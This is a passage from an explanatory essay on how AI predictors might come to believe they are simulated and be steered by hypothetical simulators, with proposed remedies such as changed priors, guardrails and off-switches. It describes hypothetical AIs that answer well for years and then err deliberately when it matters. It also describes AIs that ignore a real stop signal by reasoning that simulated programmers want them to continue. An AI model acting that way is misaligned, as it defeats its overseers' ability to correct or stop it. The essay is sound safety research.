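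A precaution against self-fulfilling forecasts can have the same effect. Hubinger and colleagues consider having people promise to ignore the model's output whenever a random number generator produces a certain number. Developers would then condition the model on that number having come up. But such a convenient coincidence may raise the probability the model assigns to being in a simulation, because simulators could easily arrange it.

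The people whose behaviour the model predicts may also work out that someone is simulating them. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a company that makes its decisions by having a language model simulate interviews with Bill Gates. The simulated Gates might notice that someone is using his answers to run a company and conclude that he is in a simulation. If he then tries to influence the people outside, the model will output what he says, even if the model has no uncertainty about where its data came from.

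### Later work on pure predictors

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) considers AI systems that learn to predict what a human would do. It responds to Christiano's argument that beings in another universe would broadcast human behaviour to such a system and insert a mistake at a well-chosen moment.

The beings have to guess what to broadcast, and Christiano suggests that they pick at random from systems that are both important and possible to exploit. Cohen and Hutter argue that the predictor could sample from those systems directly, without any beings. Both explanations have to specify which system the data come from and where in that system to find them. The only difference is that the direct explanation needs a definition of an important and exploitable system, while the other needs a description of beings who would choose to broadcast from one.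 Cohen and Hutter think the definition is much shorter.

Cohen and Hutter add that intelligence alone wouldn't make beings act this way. The beings would also have to be willing to devote resources to a scheme that might be futile and whose success they could never check. They say that if beings were the simpler explanation, we should also believe that something like Descartes' demon has been feeding us our observations all our lives.

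Christiano's earlier critic made much the same comparison, which depends on how long the definition is. A computer would need an exact definition of important and exploitable systems, which could take many bits to write down. Beings who evolve in a simple universe could work out for themselves which systems to exploit, so a program containing them wouldn't need the definition. The comparison with our own lives won't persuade Matolcsi, who already thinks he is probably simulated. The argument also doesn't apply to his Oracle if it estimates its chance of being simulated by counting simulations, without comparing program lengths.

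*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a predictor much like the Oracle. It estimates how likely statements in ordinary language are to be true, given a fixed set of data and a broad prior, such as one that favours short descriptions. Its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers, so it has no direct incentive to influence the world. The paper proves, under several assumptions, that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, which the paper argues would hardly ever happen by accident.

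A captured predictor might make no errors of this kind. If the prior and data imply that the predictor is probably simulated, the most accurate predictor gives the same answer as Matolcsi's Oracle. Bengio and colleagues define safety relative to the correct conclusions from the prior and data, and set aside cases where someone has designed the prior or data to cause harm. They expect that few explanations under a broad prior could support a difficult harmful plan, because most lack the necessary coordination. Christiano's argument challenges that expectation, since a short program that runs for long enough can produce civilisations capable of such coordination.

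Their design also includes a guardrail that withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that giving it would raise the odds of harm too much compared with staying silent. Suppose that in reality the Oracle's answer would have an 80% chance of leading to a disastrous surrender, and silence would have a 10% chance. Answering then raises the odds of disaster by a factor of 36. If the predictor assigns a 99% probability to being in a simulation where no such disaster can happen, its estimates fall to 0.8% and 0.1%. Answering still raises the odds by a factor of about eight, so a strict enough guardrail would block the answer. But if the predictor also expected the simulators to cause a disaster in 1% of the simulations where the Oracle stayed silent, it would rate silence as more dangerous than answering, and the guardrail would let the answer through.

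## Whether the belief is a mistake, and what a designer could change

Matolcsi's Oracle honestly reported what its evidence supported, and the humans who followed its advice still lost territory. What they should change depends on whether the Oracle was wrong to believe it was simulated. If the belief comes from a flaw in the prior, they can look for a better prior. If the belief is sound, a better prior would lead to it too, so they have to change what the Oracle does with the belief.

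### If the belief is sound

According to *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth used to think that the universal prior made no mistake here, because he expected its beliefs to track reality. He thought that if it gave serious weight to simulators interfering with it, we should too, and that nobody had attacked it. A commenter on Xu's essay similarly thought that if the argument works, it shows that reality is hostile. On this view, designers should keep the prior and build agents that can cope with hostile simulators.

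Alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, who told the story of the seven wizards in her review of Xu's essay, described evidence that would make the belief reasonable. Physicists have measured the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, but can't explain its value. Someone might study simple universes and their civilisations and find that simulators like to run worlds with exactly that value. An explanation that predicted ten digits of the constant would gain about 33 bits over one that left them to chance, and an AI would be right to take simulators seriously on that basis.

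The designer can then ask for importance-weighted answers, or build an agent that refuses to comply with simulators. Importance weighting has failed if the answer still changes when the agent takes simulators into account. That could happen if the odds of being simulated exceeded the ratio of the real stakes to the simulated ones.

A commenter asked Kosoy whether she would believe the simulators' story herself after enough study. If so, she seemed to be on their side, and if not, it was unclear why an AI with human-like priors would believe it. Kosoy answered that the AI and its user could disagree, as the Oracle and the farmer did, because simulators have more reason to target a superintelligence than a milkmaid in the same world. She also suspected, though she wasn't sure, that people partly avoid the problem by describing the physical world first and then themselves as part of it.

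### A predictor that doesn't expect to be part of the world

Kosoy calls an agent cartesian if its hypotheses refer directly to its own inputs and actions. Each hypothesis then needs a bridge rule to connect its physics to those inputs, and this rule serves as a pointer. Simulators gain weight by making their record easy to point to. She thinks any agent is at risk if it has cartesian hypotheses, a preference for simple explanations, and enough intelligence to study possible simulators. Every powerful learner needs the preference for simplicity, and a designer who relies on the AI's limited intelligence for protection loses it when the AI improves. She therefore wants to remove the cartesian hypotheses.

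Wyeth came to a similar diagnosis in 2025. We know that anything making inferences about our universe is part of it, but the universal prior doesn't assign high probability in advance to being run on a computer. It also assigns low probability to its data coming from a robot's sensors, so explanations that account for this gain weight.

Wyeth compares this to an argument that someone who believes the mind is separate from the body should also believe in God. To such a person, it seems unlikely that they would be a thinking being and not a rock unless another thinking being made the universe and takes an interest in those who resemble Him. According to the argument, they should therefore work out what He wants and do it, in case He overturns the natural order to punish them. Wyeth first thought that Occam's razor was enough to reject such arguments. He now thinks that Solomonoff induction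 gives them more weight than we would, though he still guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice.

In the earlier example, it took 400 bits to point to our camera, including 150 to say that it fed an important decision, and the simulated explanation was 30 bits shorter. Suppose that 100 of those 150 bits say that the data belong to a predictor, and the other 50 say that its decision matters. If the prior were restricted to data belonging to predictors, the camera would need only 300 bits, compared with 370 for the simulated explanation. The odds would be $2^{70}$ to one against being simulated. But the simulated explanation would still save the other 50 bits. If describing the simulators' universe and where to read its output took 40 bits instead of 120, the simulated explanation would be 10 bits shorter than the camera's, and the odds would be about a thousand to one in favor of being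 simulated.

Christiano made this objection to Kosoy. He agreed that removing bridge rules takes away one of the simulators' advantages, but said they would still gain by concentrating on important decisions. He thought the agent would have to evaluate actions by their consequences, using induction only as a means to that end.

Kosoy's remedy is infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory whose hypotheses describe the physical world without bridge rules. Its agents evaluate whole policies, as in updateless decision theory, instead of forecasting their own experiences. She claims only that hostile explanations lose their astronomical advantage under this theory, not that it removes them.

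That could make another safeguard practical, in which an AI acts only if the action is safe under every explanation it considers reasonably probable. If it counts every explanation, however improbable, the action will always be unsafe under at least one of them, and the AI will never act. But if it ignores the improbable ones, it may leave out the true one. Christiano estimated that the true explanation would have to be within about 30 bits of the hostile ones, meaning it has at least about a billionth of their weight.

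Kosoy also suspected that an agreement theorem holds for agents of this kind, so that an AI and its user in the same universe would reach the same beliefs, but she had neither a proof nor an exact statement of it. If two such agents shared all their evidence and still disagreed about simulators, the theory would have failed as an answer to anthropic capture.

One commenter doubted that programmers would have such fine control over what an AI considers. People seem to learn any bridge rules they have, rather than get them from the genome. Kosoy replied that programmers do control the choice, because they write code that works for some hypotheses and not others. But she worried that a cartesian agent might learn physicalism by itself, by finding a hypothesis that is itself a physicalist agent with the goal of gaining weight as a hypothesis. The designer would then have to worry about this new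 agent's goals as well as the simulators.

Another reviewer of Xu's essay expected the problem to disappear once theorists had a good account of predictors that are part of the world they predict. Solomonoff induction's guarantee means that simulators lose their influence in a computable world once the predictor has enough data. But the ideal predictor isn't computable, so the guarantee doesn't cover worlds that contain another one or react to its output. For example, someone could run a copy of the predictor to learn its next forecast and then make the opposite happen. AIXI also loses the guarantee, because its inputs depend on its own actions.

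Several researchers have since worked on agents of this kind. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without believing that the game is simulating him. They study "joint AIXI", which uses the universal prior to predict its own actions as well as its inputs. Even in a trivial world where each input repeats the last action, an adversary can choose a sequence of actions for which the agent never learns the rule. It is unknown whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself. Rescaling its probabilities so that they add up to 1 fixes the problem for every deterministic world.

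They consider reflective AIXI more promising. It uses a reflective oracle, a mathematical device that lets it reason consistently about worlds containing agents like itself. A program can also approximate reflective AIXI more closely the longer the program runs. But they see the agent's unlimited computing power as a serious limitation, because it is unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.

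*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to build agents whose hypotheses are whole universes, including the agent itself. A universe with several similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with dissimilar agents, because the description can reuse the same code. Each agent therefore expects similar agents to act as it does, and treats its own choices as evidence about theirs. For this reason, two copies of an agent can cooperate when they play a Prisoner's Dilemma against each other.

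An agent that reasoned like this about its simulated copies would take its own obedience as evidence that its unsimulated copy also obeys, so it would have to count the real-world losses from obeying, as Wei Dai once proposed. But an agent can predict its own actions and still be open to the simulators' influence. A program that outputs a joint record of actions and inputs by running a universe must still specify where in that universe to find the record, and simulators can still put one somewhere easy to specify. Christiano suspected that replacing Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle would leave the same problem. A proof that simulated explanations still get much more weight than unsimulated ones in one of these theories would confirm his suspicion.

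### If only the predictions matter

One could also deny that there is any fact for the belief to be wrong about. Müller (2025), in *Algorithmic idealism*, argues that physics should predict what we will experience next rather than describe what the world is like. He identifies you with your "self state", the information that makes you up at a given moment. Your next experience follows from that state by universal induction, which he treats as a law of nature rather than just a good way to reason.

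The same self state may occur in an original world and in many simulations. Müller thinks it is a category mistake to ask which of these you are in, because you are the state and not one of its occurrences. But you can ask which occurrence best matches what you will experience. In his example, either life goes on as usual, or a creature's face replaces the Moon and the creature says it created your world. He concludes that life will probably go on as usual, however many simulations there are. He therefore rejects the indifference principle in Bostrom's argument.

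Müller gives a strange account of what happens when someone intervenes in a simulation. Suppose you are watching Charlie, who lives in a simulated world on your computer. You put a giant pink rabbit next to her house, and the Charlie on your screen is astonished. According to Müller, Charlie's own future depends only on her state before you intervened, and induction from that state predicts no rabbit, so she will probably go on living in a world without one. The figure on your screen is now a "probabilistic changeling". She is perhaps just as conscious, but watching her no longer reliably shows you what happens to Charlie. For similar reasons, Müller thinks that shutting down a simulation doesn't generally end the lives of its inhabitants. An AI that agreed would have little reason to fear simulators who threatened to turn it off.

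But the theory relies on universal induction, and Christiano's argument calls the predictions of universal induction into question. Müller considers the world with the rabbit less likely because it takes more bits to describe. That makes sense if a program has to specify the rabbit separately. But if you, your computer and your sense of humour all arose from simple physics, a program that runs your world produces the rabbit without extra bits. Müller notes that induction from Charlie's state might yield the outer world with the simulation running in it. In that case, Müller's law would give the rabbit some probability, and Charlie might really see it.

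Müller acknowledges that his conclusion about simulations still needs a rigorous proof. He suggests using his earlier calculation about Boltzmann brains (minds that form briefly by chance out of random matter) as a guide. But simulators, unlike Boltzmann brains, can choose to appear where a short program will find them. A proof that universal induction expects interventions at important moments would refute his reassuring conclusion, though his law could still be right.

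Müller's view also doesn't help the "do what I mean" AI, whose real and simulated programmers may type exactly the same thing but want different things. If there is no fact about which programmers the AI has, it can't use that fact to choose its goal. A designer who accepted his view would have to define the goal some other way, for example by what the AI will observe.

### Changing the prior

Xu discusses the speed prior, which penalises slow programs by adding the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A program of ℓ bits that runs for t steps then has a weight of about

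$$2^{-(\ell+\log_2 t)}=\frac{2^{-\ell}}{t}$$

If the simulated explanation is 30 bits shorter but takes a million times as long to run, it loses about 20 bits and is still ahead by 10. The unsimulated explanation also loses bits if it runs our universe from the beginning. Another commenter suggested a far harsher penalty of one bit per step. That would rule out the simulators, but it would also rule out nearly every physical explanation, because a program that took a million steps would lose a million bits.

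A designer could instead set a fixed limit on running time. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* prefers a predictor that gives equal weight to all programs of a given length that finish within a given time. This predictor keeps a version of Solomonoff's guarantee when compared with other predictors within those limits.

The critic replied that this limit would exclude our own universe, which takes an enormous amount of computation to run. The predictor would instead find whatever fast program worked, perhaps a learning algorithm with its own prior and goals. That program could predict accurately for years and then give a wrong answer on purpose when it mattered. The guarantee would allow this. If it permits a total loss of 1,000 bits and each confident error loses 10, the program can make 100 such errors. The critic offered to pay perhaps $400 for a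 post explaining why the guarantee ruled out such programs. The defender thought that a general learner running another program would almost never be the shortest way to make the same predictions. The critic thought it could be, in a world that takes more bits to describe than a learner does.

Kosoy expects penalties on running time to fail for another reason. An intelligent AI can estimate what simulators are likely to do without running their universe, just as we can make predictions about a country without simulating each citizen. A program could therefore run fast enough to avoid a large penalty and still change its answers according to what it thought simulators wanted. Developers might miss this if they tested the program only on unimportant questions.

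Kosoy has proposed a mixed prior that treats physics and bridge rules differently. To draw an explanation from it:

1. Draw a program from the universal prior to serve as the physics.
2. Draw a number m from a distribution that often gives very large values, with probabilities proportional to $m^{-1-\alpha}$ for a small α.
3. Draw a random finite automaton with m states. This is a simple machine that reads a stream of bits and moves between its states according to a fixed table.
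4. Feed the output of the physics into the automaton, which produces the data.

The physics should have a short description but can take very long to run, while the automaton has to work quickly but can have an enormous table. Kosoy argued that simulators would no longer gain much by making their data easy to find, because every explanation is already allowed a large bridge rule. This prior differs from the universal prior only by a constant factor, but the simulators' advantage is also only a constant factor.

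Christiano had considered a similar idea and worried about giant universes that perform every possible computation. Their physics can be very simple, and the bridge rule could then use its allowance to pick out whichever computation gives the right data. Kosoy replied that the allowance doesn't make this free. Suppose the automaton needs n particular states to pick out the right computation. There are about $m^n$ ways to choose which of its m states play those roles. Each has two moves, one for reading a 0 and one for reading a 1, and each move has a 1/m chance of leading to the right place. The probability is therefore about

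$$m^n\times m^{-2n}=m^{-n}$$

With a million states in total and 100 particular ones, this is $10^{-600}$, or about $2^{-1993}$. Choosing the same computation with a 100-bit program in the physics would have a weight of $2^{-100}$, so the giant universe is a much worse explanation.

But the same formula also seems to penalize bridge rules that read the real camera. If reading the real camera takes ten additional particular states compared with reading the simulators' copy, the unsimulated explanation falls about 200 bits further behind, unless many different automata would do equally well. Kosoy hoped to prove that two agents in the same universe with roughly the same information would reach similar beliefs under this prior as α approached zero. A counterexample would show that the prior doesn't work as intended.

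Christiano also feared that simulators could exploit any error remaining in the prior. Kosoy was more optimistic. If a prior wrongly favours universes of a certain kind, the simulators it favours will probably have evolved in such universes and share the same bias. They would then target other universes of that kind and compete less well with the true explanation of ours. Christiano preferred a predictor that could keep up with the simulators. If they can detect that some decisions matter more than others, it should detect this too and give those decisions more weight.

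A designer also chooses the programming language used to define the prior. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that an unlucky or adversarial choice can make AIXI misbehave drastically. Xu suggests choosing the language at random. If only one language in a million suits a particular civilisation of simulators, a random choice has a one in a million chance of suiting them. But the chosen language may suit other simulators, and it could be one that makes AIXI misbehave.

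A designer could check for this by asking the same questions in several languages. If the answers agree on routine matters but differ on an important decision, the choice of language determines the decision. Agreement would be less informative, since simulators who did well in all of those languages could influence all the answers.

### Keeping distant minds out of the AI's reasoning

Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* proposes that the first advanced AI should not think about aliens at all, unless its makers are extremely confident in its robustness and its values. Thinking about aliens could lead the AI to conclude that it is in a simulation, or to give in to blackmail by a superintelligence it has imagined. It might also model a hostile superintelligence in such detail that the model escapes its control, or create conscious beings by modelling an alien civilisation. An AI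 built for limited tasks has no known need to take these risks.

It would be hard to keep an AI from considering whether it is simulated, because the subject comes up naturally. An AI that wondered why we see no signs of other civilisations would soon consider what advanced civilisations do. In a comment on the Arbital article about coercion by distant superintelligences, Christiano called it "pretty futile" to keep sophisticated AIs from considering scenarios that humans can imagine. He argued elsewhere that removing hostile explanations from a predictor would make it less capable, because some of them contain better reasoning than the predictor's own.

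A commenter on the Arbital proposal doubted that the danger was worth discussing. They argued that speculating about aliens would be the best way to make an AI powerful only if ordinary development were extremely slow. They added that by the time an AI had enough computing power for such speculation, it would also be thinking about how to think, and would need to judge its own robustness anyway. The reply was that an AI whose goals stop it from using most of its abilities could be very capable and still be in danger from a smaller, hostile mind inside it that had no such restraint.

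A milder version would change what the AI wants to think about. One commenter on Kosoy's review suggested making an AI averse to revising its whole picture of the world because of arguments about its own place there. If useful work seemed to require such a revision, the AI would stop and ask a human. The commenter thought this might be good enough for an early AI that helped people build better ones. Kosoy thought designers might be able to train this aversion, but not easily.

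Developers could test whether the AI keeps simulators out of its reasoning by giving it information that should matter only to someone thinking about simulators. They might show it a convincing argument that most civilisations run simulations, then ask it about tomorrow's weather or the courtyard. If its forecasts change, it has failed the test.

### Correcting the AI by direct observation

Operators can also leave the AI's beliefs alone and control one of its inputs. Arbital warns about designs in which the AI's beliefs about its environment could lead to disaster without a check from direct observation. It suggests giving the programmers a switch that sends the AI a signal. A distant superintelligence may change what the AI believes about its programmers, but it can't stop the real programmers from pressing the switch.

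The AI's rule for responding to the signal makes a large difference. Suppose it is 99.99% confident that its programmers are simulated. If it has to stop whenever the signal arrives, it stops whether or not that belief is true. But if it has to stop only when its true programmers want it to, it first has to decide who they are. It may then conclude that the simulated programmers want it to continue, even though the real ones have pressed the switch.

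Operators could also try to correct the belief itself, but as Yudkowsky pointed out, a process that removes only false beliefs won't remove this one if the simulations exist. Operators could test whether correction works by correcting the AI each time it forecasts an intervention that doesn't happen. The method has failed if the AI explains every correction as something that simulated operators would also have sent, and its next forecast is just as confident.

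Passing that test would not be enough, because simulators may care about only one decision. The reviewer who wanted a better account of embedded predictors thought that people could train the simulators' influence away if they could recognise the right answer in every relevant kind of case. Christiano replied that they would also have to find those cases beforehand, or the AI could behave perfectly in training and fail catastrophically the first time it met one. If the decision is irreversible, the operators may have to press the switch before they know whether anything is wrong.
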